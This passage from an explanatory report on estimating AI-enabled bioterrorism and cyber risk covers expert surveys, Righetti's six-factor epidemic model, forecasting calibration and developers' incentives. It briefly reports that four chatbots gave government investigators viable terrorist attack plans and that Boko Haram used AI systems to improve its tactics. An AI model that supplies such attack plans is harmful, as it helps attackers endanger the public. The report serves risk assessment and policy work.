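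Pooling did help, with the median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Individuals were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would be useless for the questions in this field, because it would be wrong in the one year that matters, when something does change. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Experts had given a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

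### The 2026 survey of 272 experts

A more recent survey produced much higher numbers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that might kill millions of people. NDTV Profit's report on the same survey gave 21% for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons.

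In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe by late 2030 in two scenarios. For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts' average estimate was 21% if governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and 12% if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The estimates for AI with dangerous capabilities were almost identical, at 21.5% and 12%. The report doesn't specify what those efforts are, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

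Both figures are probabilities of a catastrophe, which could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The category also covers everything from governments' autonomous weapons to one person misusing a chatbot, so a developer can't take 21% as the risk from misuse of its model.

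The question format may have raised the estimates. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who had no idea and spread the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%. Most experts can't have done this, because the averages for other risks were often much lower, but a few such answers would raise a mean considerably. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across their 10% reference line.

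If the risk were the same every year, 21% over five years would be about 4.6% a year, or 15 times the 0.3% in the epidemic study. Most of that gap could come from the questions:

| | Event | Period | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Medians of 0.8% (superforecasters) and 3% (experts) |
| Williams and colleagues | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people | 2028 | Expert median of 0.3%, or 1.5% if the virology condition is met |
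| Saeri and colleagues | Weapons or cyberattacks using AI cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Means of 21%, or 12% with mitigations |

### What happened after the Lugar survey

The forecasts in one older survey can now be checked against events. In 2005 the office of Richard Lugar, a US senator who worked on arms control, surveyed 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. Their answers implied a chance of roughly 50% that someone would carry out a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack somewhere in the world within five years, and 70% within ten.

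By 2015 there had been no nuclear or radiological attack and no biological attack with mass casualties. But in August 2013 a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and by some counts more than a thousand. The UN confirmed the use of sarin, and the United States and others blamed the Syrian government. The specialists' forecast came true if it included a government's attack in a civil war, but not if it was only about terrorism, as many readers would assume.

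Even on the stricter reading, a decade without an attack is only moderate evidence against the specialists. A forecaster who put the chance of an attack at 70% would expect no attack 30% of the time, while one who put it at 10% would expect none 90% of the time. The absence of an attack therefore favours the lower forecast by three to one. Someone who found the two forecasts equally credible in 2005 should have put 75% on the lower one by 2015. This isn't enough to discredit the specialists, but anyone using similar surveys today should allow for the possibility that such panels overestimate the risk.

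### Wording, tiny probabilities and the choice of panel

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than anything the respondent knows. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") than when they answered in percentages. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the drop was caused by the odds format or by the examples of very unlikely events that came with it. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a weaker effect among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even if wording changed experts' answers only tenfold, that would be larger than the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5%.

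People are also bad at telling very small probabilities apart, and ordinary forecasting practice doesn't teach them to. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% will look right almost every time. Even if the true chance of each event were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events happened. The answer format can also add error. Suppose 100 experts all believe that a risk is 0.1%, but the form accepts only whole percentages. If 80 of them enter zero and 20 enter 1%, the mean is 0.2%, twice what each expert believes, and the median is zero.

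A large panel doesn't cure an error that its members share. Experts read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues, so their mistakes tend to go in the same direction. If the errors of any two of *n* people have a correlation of *ρ*, and everyone is equally reliable, their average is only as good as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 46 is worth about 3.2 independent people and a panel of 272 about 3.3. The 95% interval that Saeri and colleagues give for their 21%, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might vary between samples of similar experts. It can't show whether experts of that kind are all too worried or not worried enough.

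Discussion can make a panel look more certain without making it more accurate. When Parry and colleagues questioned 65 of their respondents again, after showing them the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts, the spread of answers narrowed. The trial results were new evidence and a good reason to move closer together, but the other respondents' forecasts were a weaker reason. Some procedures have people answer privately before and after they talk, so that the organiser can see what the discussion changed.

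People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. About 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on catastrophic risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. For the 2026 survey, Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through their database and referrals, and 163 of them completed it. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. At a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the audience's median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was around 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to come.

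In the invented panel of five, the person who answered 10% could be an alarmist or the only one who has seen the relevant intelligence. If that person is too busy to reply, the arithmetic mean falls from 2.3% to 0.38%, and the model is within the risk limit.

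## From factors to a verdict: a worked bioterrorism estimate

Losing one answer from a panel of five was enough to reverse a verdict, and a full estimate combines many such judgments. Few people have published an estimate that goes from a capability test to a number of deaths. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, did so in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

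Righetti's model covers a single scenario, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make and release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose epidemics because they can kill far more people than most other biological attacks, and lone attackers because they are unlikely to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. Since he leaves out states and organised groups, he suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, say that the field's focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves other threats dangerously under-examined. Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

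### The six factors

The model multiplies six factors:

$$\text{expected deaths a year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

*A* is the number of people with a given education who could afford the equipment. Righetti estimates it for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. He scaled US degree statistics up to the whole world, so the evidence for this factor is relatively good.

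*L*, the share of each group who could make a virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory, depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers who put in one month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Based on the survey answers he used, 63% of the STEM group's chance of success comes from people who would persist for at least a year. To raise the group's success rate by much, an AI system would have to help the many who give up after three to six months.

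The evidence for *L* is weak. Righetti knew of no public study of how well non-experts do at such laboratory work when he wrote, so he relied on an earlier expert panel, a survey and error rates in other technical jobs. The success rates in Hong and colleagues' later trial can't simply replace his, because its participants did the tasks separately. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that limited data and evaluations still make it harder to set credible baselines in this field.

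*O* is the share of those able to make the virus who would also get past practical obstacles such as the police. An estimate for the average graduate would be too low, because people who have mastered the laboratory work are probably more capable.

*R* is the share who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. Righetti based it mainly on reference classes and gave the survey answers less weight because some seemed unreasonably high to him. *E* is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which he put at about 20%. *D* is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, which he estimated at about 2.5 million from the history of natural epidemics.

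### From 0.15% to 1.0% a year

Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI systems pass two tests. In a three-month trial, they enable an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus. They also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average, compared with the 3.5 that teams with only the internet had scored. He assumes no additional safeguards, so his result is the risk before mitigation.

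The table shows the factors that differ between groups, with an arrow where AI changes them. Its last row multiplies the printed central values.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Not caught or otherwise stopped (*O*) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Try in a given year, per million (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
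| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The chances in the last row add up to 0.79% without AI and 5.6% with it. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% and 1.1%.

Righetti's own simulations, which include the uncertainty in each factor, give similar results. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year.

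In the AI scenario, STEM graduates also account for most of the attacks, while the share from biology PhDs falls from about three-quarters today to a fifth.

Nearly half of the estimated increase comes from a guess about motivation rather than from the tests, and no laboratory trial can check that guess. Righetti assumed that more people would try if they knew that AI had improved their chances, so he doubled *R* for everyone without a biology PhD. If *R* stays the same, the same multiplication gives an increase of about 0.5 percentage points instead of almost 1.0.

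Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mostly because each epidemic kills more people. A limit on the probability of an epidemic would capture little of this increase in expected deaths.

He concludes that the first AI scenario would already meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition describes how bad an event is, not how much harm to expect in an average year. A single epidemic with 10,000 deaths would meet it however unlikely the epidemic was.

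### Why the printed factors don't multiply to the printed results

Recalculating the model's results reveals several mismatches. The most confusing is in Righetti's summary tables, where the row for *O* is labeled "% would still be caught or otherwise stopped" and lists 67% for biology PhDs. His chapter on the factors gives nearly the same numbers as success rates, which must be the right reading. Taken literally, the label would mean that PhDs get caught far more often than novices. It would also imply that about 306,000 people could carry out an attack today, when his result is 89,000. Treating the numbers as success rates gives about 124,000.

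The chapter's text describes raising the success rate for novices to 50%, but its table has 26%. The printed results fit 26%. With 50%, the AI scenario would add about 1.8 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, not 0.9.

Some gaps come from rounding. The 20% chance of an epidemic, for example, is rounded up from 16%, the product of three guesses (40%, 50% and 80%).

Other discrepancies arise because the central results are medians, and the sum of several medians needn't equal the median of the total. Righetti's simulated medians for the yearly chance of an attack are 0.35% for biology PhDs, 0.1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, yet his median for all three groups together is 1%. Both figures can be correct, because the total is high whenever the chance for any one group is high.

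The printed figure for expected deaths also differs from the product of its factors, for a similar reason. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, almost twice the printed 2,000. But 2.5 million is close to the mean of Righetti's range for an epidemic, which runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its median is about 1 million, which gives 1,500 deaths a year.

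### What drives the spread

Righetti obtained his intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer ran the calculation 100,000 times, each time drawing a random value for each factor from its range and multiplying the values together. The median is the middle result, and the interval contains 90% of the results. The factors are rarely all high at once, so this interval is much narrower than one whose upper end comes from multiplying all the high values together.

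The effect of each factor can be worked out by hand if the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For biology PhDs, the top of the range is 10 times the bottom for *A*, 10 times for *L*, 2.5 times for *O* and 100 times for *R*. The squares of the logarithms add:

$$\sqrt{(\ln 10)^2+(\ln 10)^2+(\ln 2.5)^2+(\ln 100)^2}\approx 5.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{5.7}\approx 300$$

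The range should therefore span a factor of about 300, which matches Righetti's simulated range for this group, 0.02% to 6% a year. About two-thirds of the sum under the root comes from *R*. If a perfect trial measured *L* exactly, the range would shrink only from 300-fold to about 190-fold.

Righetti likewise names the share of biology PhDs who would try as a main source of uncertainty, along with the severity of the worst epidemics. *D* also spans a factor of 100, so the estimates of deaths are even less certain than the estimates of probability. Most of the sources he compares put the average epidemic at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

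His figures for *R* are also inconsistent. In an appendix, he concludes that any given person has about a one-in-a-billion chance per year of seriously trying to cause an epidemic, but his model uses 0.03 per million for STEM graduates, or one in 33 million, which is 30 times higher.

Part of the gap may come from an error in one of his reference classes, plots to assassinate a US president. The main text gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, but the appendix gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix must be right, because 175 million adults over almost 80 years make about 14 billion person-years, and dividing that by 32 plots gives a little over 400 million person-years per plot. If we use the appendix's rate for everyone without a biology PhD, and still double it in the AI scenario, AI adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

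### What eleven reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review a draft and estimate every factor themselves. He advised them to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. They saw the overall figure the model calculated from their answers and could give a different one if they disagreed. He later showed them a summary of everyone's answers and let them revise their own.

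| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly probability with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year today | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of epidemic risk isn't independent confirmation either, since he co-wrote it and drew on it.

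The pooled figures also hide a lot of disagreement. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor didn't overlap. Three reviewers objected to the assumption that AI would lead more people to try, which one called "too speculative". Another wrote that the process seemed likely to compound errors and that they lost track of what they thought during it. The reviewers' typical range widened with each stage, covering a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

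### Applying a limit of one percentage point

Suppose that a regulator allows an AI model to add at most one percentage point to the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, and that a single model is responsible for all of Righetti's AI scenario. Righetti sets no such limit and did not make the calculations below.

On the medians, the increase is 1.05 − 0.15 = 0.90 percentage points, and the model passes.

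We can also estimate the means, if the two distributions are roughly lognormal. For a lognormal distribution with median *m* and spread *σ*, the 95th percentile is *m* × e^(1.645*σ*) and the mean is *m* × e^(*σ*²/2). The median and the upper bound are therefore enough to find the mean. Without AI, the upper bound is 1.4%:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(1.4/0.15)}{1.645}\approx 1.36, \qquad \text{mean} \approx 0.15\% \times e^{0.92} \approx 0.4\%$$

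With AI, it is 12.75% before rounding:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(12.75/1.05)}{1.645}\approx 1.52, \qquad \text{mean} \approx 1.05\% \times e^{1.15} \approx 3.3\%$$

The increase in the mean is about 2.9 percentage points, almost three times the limit, and the model fails.

The lognormal shape is an assumption, but the failure doesn't depend on its details. Fitting the curves to Righetti's lower bounds instead of his upper bounds gives an increase of about 1.8 points. A lognormal curve also allows probabilities above 100%, but capping them lowers the mean by only about 0.1 points. Righetti also estimates the increase directly, at about one point with a range of 0.1 to 10, and the same method gives a mean of 2.7 points for that estimate.

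The reviewers' pooled estimates stay within the limit whether the increase is measured by the median (0.5 points) or the mean (about 0.8 points). But their upper bound of 3.3% is the median of the individual upper bounds, so about half of the reviewers presumably gave a higher one. Averaging all eleven distributions would give those higher answers full weight and might put the increase over the limit.

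There is a good argument for using the mean rather than the median. If each simulation is an equally plausible description of the world, the overall chance of an epidemic next year is the average across all of them. The difference between two means is also the mean of the differences, which isn't generally true of medians. In statistics, an "expected" number of deaths is a mean. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are medians across his simulations, and the same lognormal fit gives means of about 9,000 and 81,000.

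The case against the mean is that it depends heavily on the least certain part of the estimate. In the AI scenario, about 45% of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where the yearly probability is above 12.75%. In an example Righetti gave his reviewers, a lognormal range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a mean of 2.7 million, which falls to 1.7 million if nothing above 10 million is possible. An assessor who can't rule out an extreme value could therefore block a useful model under a limit on the mean. But a limit on the median would let a developer ignore even well-founded warnings about the worst cases, as long as those cases made up less than half of the distribution.

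A regulator could specify the chance of error it will tolerate instead of using either statistic. For instance, it might require the developer to show a 95% probability that the increase is below one point. Righetti's upper bound for the increase is 10 points, so his whole distribution would have to shift down tenfold, to a median of 0.1 points, before the model passed. Under the median rule, a model can pass with nearly an even chance that its true increase is over the limit. Two assessors who accept all of Righetti's numbers can still reach opposite verdicts unless the regulator specifies the statistic or the tolerated chance of error.

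Test results are uncertain too, but over a much smaller range than Righetti's interval for the yearly probability in the AI scenario, which spans a factor of 85. If a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, sampling error gives a 90% interval of about 54% to 66%. If six of 50 people succeed in a laboratory trial, the 90% interval for the true success rate is roughly 6% to 22%, less than a factor of four.

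## Checking whether an estimate deserves trust

Righetti's interval for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and nobody knows whether the true figure lies inside it. The usual way to check a forecaster is to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. A weather service that gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days can check whether it rained on about 30 of them. Someone who estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe gets only one result a year, almost always that no catastrophe occurred.

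The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the two median estimates from the 2025 study of epidemic risk, 0.3% a year and 1.5% if LLMs reach certain abilities. Suppose one assessor thinks 0.3% is right for today's world and another thinks 1.5% is. An observer finds them equally credible and wants odds of 20 to 1 before choosing. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% on the first estimate and 98.5% on the second, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only about 1.012. The number of quiet years needed is

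$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^{n}=20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.997/0.985)}\approx 247$$

After ten years without an epidemic, the observer should give the lower estimate a probability of only 53%. An epidemic is five times as likely under the higher estimate (1.5 ÷ 0.3), so a single one shifts the odds toward that estimate fivefold. That is far short of 20 to 1, but it is enough to cancel the evidence from 133 years without an epidemic. Even if the lower estimate is right, there is about an even chance of at least one epidemic in 247 years.

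The assessors could collect as much evidence in one year by making similar forecasts about 247 unrelated rare events. But that would test their general skill with small probabilities, and someone who is good at forecasting dam failures may be bad at forecasting terrorism.

### Near misses and smaller harms

Attacks that fail partway are more common than attacks that succeed, so they provide evidence sooner. In the four-step example, a group completes the first two steps 20 times as often as it completes the whole attack, with or without the model. If that ratio holds, yearly probabilities of 0.3% and 1.5% for a catastrophe imply roughly 6% and 30% for at least one group getting that far. Ten years without such a near miss would then favour the lower estimate by

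$$\left(\frac{0.94}{0.70}\right)^{10}\approx 19 \text{ to } 1$$

This assumes that somebody discovers every near miss. If half of them stay hidden, the observer has to wait about 23 years for odds of 20 to 1. A foiled plot is also ambiguous evidence, because it shows both that people are trying and that the police can stop them.

Smaller attacks provide evidence too. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They told her that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its tactics, weapons and security. This is strong evidence against assuming that terrorists won't adopt AI. It is weaker evidence about the risk of epidemics, because Boko Haram mostly used AI to get better at the kind of violence it already practised. Interviews also can't show how many of its attacks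 would have failed without AI. Juelich says that such cases have not reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about.

Past fears of terrorism show that estimates of catastrophic misuse can be too high. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that the Bush administration was preoccupied after 9/11 with terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but terrorists experimented only with crude, low-lethality weapons. Anyone who compared the fears with these smaller cases had reason to lower their estimate without waiting decades. But the article argues that AI and synthetic biology have made the old record less reassuring.

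### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

Later events can also show whether claims about how an attack will happen were right. In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper and his co-authors. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to explain what led to it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions (ones that events could prove wrong) about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur.

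Such predictions can test the parts of a risk model that can't be seen in a single total. If one model attributes 80% of the danger to open-weight systems and another attributes 20%, the first attack will shift the odds between the two models fourfold, toward the first model if the attackers use an open-weight system and toward the second if not. But the predictions can't confirm a yearly probability, because all nine could come true whether the attack happens in 2027 or in 2060.

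In an interview with the Harvard Gazette about the paper, Casper said he expects a very large incident to come from an open-weight model or from a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack using a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this prediction. But many people would then conclude that the safeguards must have been poor because they failed, and nothing could refute the prediction. Setting a standard for "poor" in advance, such as a minimum score on a published test of safeguards, would prevent that.

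He also said that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Researchers can check that with benchmarks, without waiting for an attack. His remark that "something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline, so no number of years without an incident could prove it wrong.

### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

The best-documented check on the people who make these estimates comes from the trial with 153 novices. The trial's organisers told the Forecasting Research Institute about their work in August 2025, and Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, before the results were available, what share of each group would complete all three central tasks.

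| | Internet only | LLMs and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, with biosecurity experts in between. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group wasn't bad. If the true success rate were 12%, a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. But the forecasters clearly misjudged how much the LLMs would help. If the true rate were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be roughly one in a million. Hong and colleagues' planning figures for the trial were even higher than the median forecasts.

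The virologists mainly overestimated what novices can do unaided. Their two medians differ by a factor of 1.3, almost exactly the gain that Hong and colleagues later estimated from their pooled data. The superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of two, although the gaps in percentage points are similar (10 for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters).

The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. When Parry and colleagues resampled their forecasters, the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples, but none of their tests comparing one group with the rest was statistically significant. Success rates in the trial were also low, which favored forecasters who tend to give low numbers. The same tendency had hurt forecasters on the Mathematical Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament.

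### A fall from 0.3% to 0.2%

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Such a small change may be reasonable. If laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people accounted for 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3%, removing the novices' share would leave 0.2%. The forecasters took the trial seriously, since they cut their estimates of novices' ability to complete a whole virus-making project by much more. They may also have expected the models of 2028 to be more helpful than those of 2025.

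Some of the respondents may have been slow to change their minds. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. By that pattern, learning that the success rate was 5% instead of the expected 27% should have lowered the estimate from 0.3% to about 0.13%. This is only a rough check, since a 2026 trial would be better evidence about 2028 than a 2025 one.

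The survey can't show whether 0.2% is closer to the truth than 0.3%. It would take almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe to favor 0.2% at odds of 20 to 1.

Parry and colleagues also looked at the 15 people who had been most accurate on 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters and none was a virologist. Their median estimate of the outbreak's probability was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, somewhat lower than everyone else's. But the middle half of their first estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range, so people who predicted the trial well disagreed widely about the risk.

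The narrower spread of answers in the second survey doesn't make them more trustworthy, because people can agree on a wrong number as easily as on the right one. The forecasts for a 2026 repeat of the trial show how misleading a narrow spread can be. The median forecast for the LLM group was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, the observed rate would fall in that range only if exactly five succeeded, which would happen just 18% of the time even if the true rate were 7%. Individual forecasters may well have been less certain than the range suggests, but an assessor who treated the spread between their forecasts as the uncertainty in the result would be badly overconfident.

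### Benchmark forecasts have been too low

Forecasters have made the opposite error about AI systems' test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Most participants in the 2025 epidemic study also underestimated progress on the virology test.

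The record is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the hacking benchmark in Murray's pilot. Based on respondents' explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some expected the benchmark to be hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

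So forecasters have underestimated the models and overestimated what novices can do with them. A single correction factor for every estimate can't fix both errors, because they affect different parts of the calculation. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that models will gain some ability by next year, and that it would add 1.2 percentage points to the risk. The expected increase is 0.24 points. If the ability is certain to arrive but adds only a third as much risk, the increase is 0.4 points, and the forecast was too low. If it adds only a tenth as much, the increase is 0.12 points, and the forecast was too high.

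After seeing the trial, the forecasters expected 11% of novices with LLMs to succeed in a repeat in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that this forecast could also prove too low, as the benchmark forecasts did.

### Agreement between teams

If two teams reach the same number by different routes, their agreement is a reason to trust it, provided they didn't rely on the same people and assumptions. The public work on AI and biological risk comes from a small circle. Righetti contributed to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, built his own model, and is a senior author of the laboratory trial. This overlap isn't improper and probably made each piece of work better informed, but the three sources together are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

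A more convincing check would be to give two teams the same precisely worded question and have them work without seeing each other's drafts or consulting the same experts. The teams should then compare their estimates of each factor as well as their totals. If one team expects ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and the other expects one attempt a year with a 1% chance, both will report a total of about 1% a year even though they disagree tenfold on each factor.

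### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to an estimate to see which ones could alter the result. The first invented model added one percentage point, twice the limit, with ten groups trying, half of them using it and a gain of 0.2 points for each. With invented ranges, changing one factor at a time gives:

| Factor | Plausible range | Risk added by the model |
|---|---|---|
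| Groups that try each year | 2 to 20 | 0.2 to 2.0 points |
| Share of them that use the model | 30% to 80% | 0.6 to 1.6 points |
| Gain in each group's chance of success | 0.12 to 0.4 points | 0.6 to 2.0 points |

The number of groups is the only factor that can, by itself, bring the model's contribution below half a point. A better laboratory trial would narrow the range in the last row without changing whether the model passes, so the developer would learn more by studying attempts. But changing one factor at a time can miss the effect of combinations. If the share and the gain are both at the bottom of their ranges, the model adds only 0.36 points and passes.

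Hong and colleagues similarly reanalyzed their data. Other statistical models gave much the same overall effect but different effects for individual tasks. When they counted only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the LLM group's advantage in cell culture became statistically significant.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of catastrophe forecasts, calls for this kind of scrutiny, asking readers to examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind claims that look precise. But a sensitivity analysis can only vary what is already in the model. If a scenario missing from the table would add another 0.4 points, varying the three factors won't reveal it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main limitation of current AI risk analysis is that analysts haven't anticipated many possible catastrophes, partly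 because they tend to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios as part of the analysis.

### The incentive to produce a low estimate

Once a limit can stop a release, the developer has a financial reason to want a low number. It can often get one without lying. If the developer chooses a value 30% lower for each of the three factors in the table, all well within the plausible ranges, the model adds

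$$1.0 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.34 \text{ points}$$

and passes. Choosing the assessor can have the same effect. If five consultants work independently and each has a 20% chance of producing an estimate below the limit, there is a 67% chance that at least one will, and the developer could publish only that one.

There seems to be no public evidence that AI developers' risk estimates are biased in this way, but developers have published so few numerical estimates that outsiders could hardly detect it. Developers do work under conditions that could produce such a bias. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that they measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) also reports that panels on AI and cyber risk repeatedly identified misaligned incentives and liability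 structures as a gap in governance.

A high estimate can serve someone's interests too. Officials may estimate high because they fear blame for an attack they failed to predict, and a security company can use alarming figures to sell its services. Breakthrough Journal mentions a suspicion that AI companies call for a slowdown because they want to spend less on the race.

Using outside assessors removes the most obvious conflict of interest, unless the developer picks them and can decline to hire them again. A regulator could instead assign the assessors and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. It could also require every assessor to publish forecasts of trial results before they are known. An assessor who repeatedly predicted success rates of 5% when the actual rates were 30% would then lose credibility before any catastrophe occurred.

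Another remedy is to give each factor to a different team and have a third party multiply the results. The people estimating the number of attempts would not see the capability results, so they couldn't tell which answer would bring the total below the limit. The laboratory trial used blinding for a similar reason. Hong and colleagues relaxed one criterion for success after the trial had ended, but they didn't yet know who had used AI, which makes the change less suspicious. Blinding is harder in a risk model because the number of attempts may depend on how much the AI helps. The team estimating attempts could deal with this by giving several answers, such as how many groups would try if AI doubled their chances of success or multiplied them by five.

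Regulators can also make their own estimates. They have no product to sell, but they would need developers' usage data as well as their own intelligence. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to decide which level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Juelich reports that in November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Developers don't control either check, but both measure capability, which is only one part of a risk estimate.

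## Setting and applying a capability threshold

Both government checks, and most of the rules that developers have written for themselves, cover only what a model can do. A developer with a capability threshold doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are every time it trains a model. But it still has to decide which ability matters, how much of it is too much and how to test for it, and each of these decisions requires some idea of how the harm would happen.

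### From a harm scenario to a threshold

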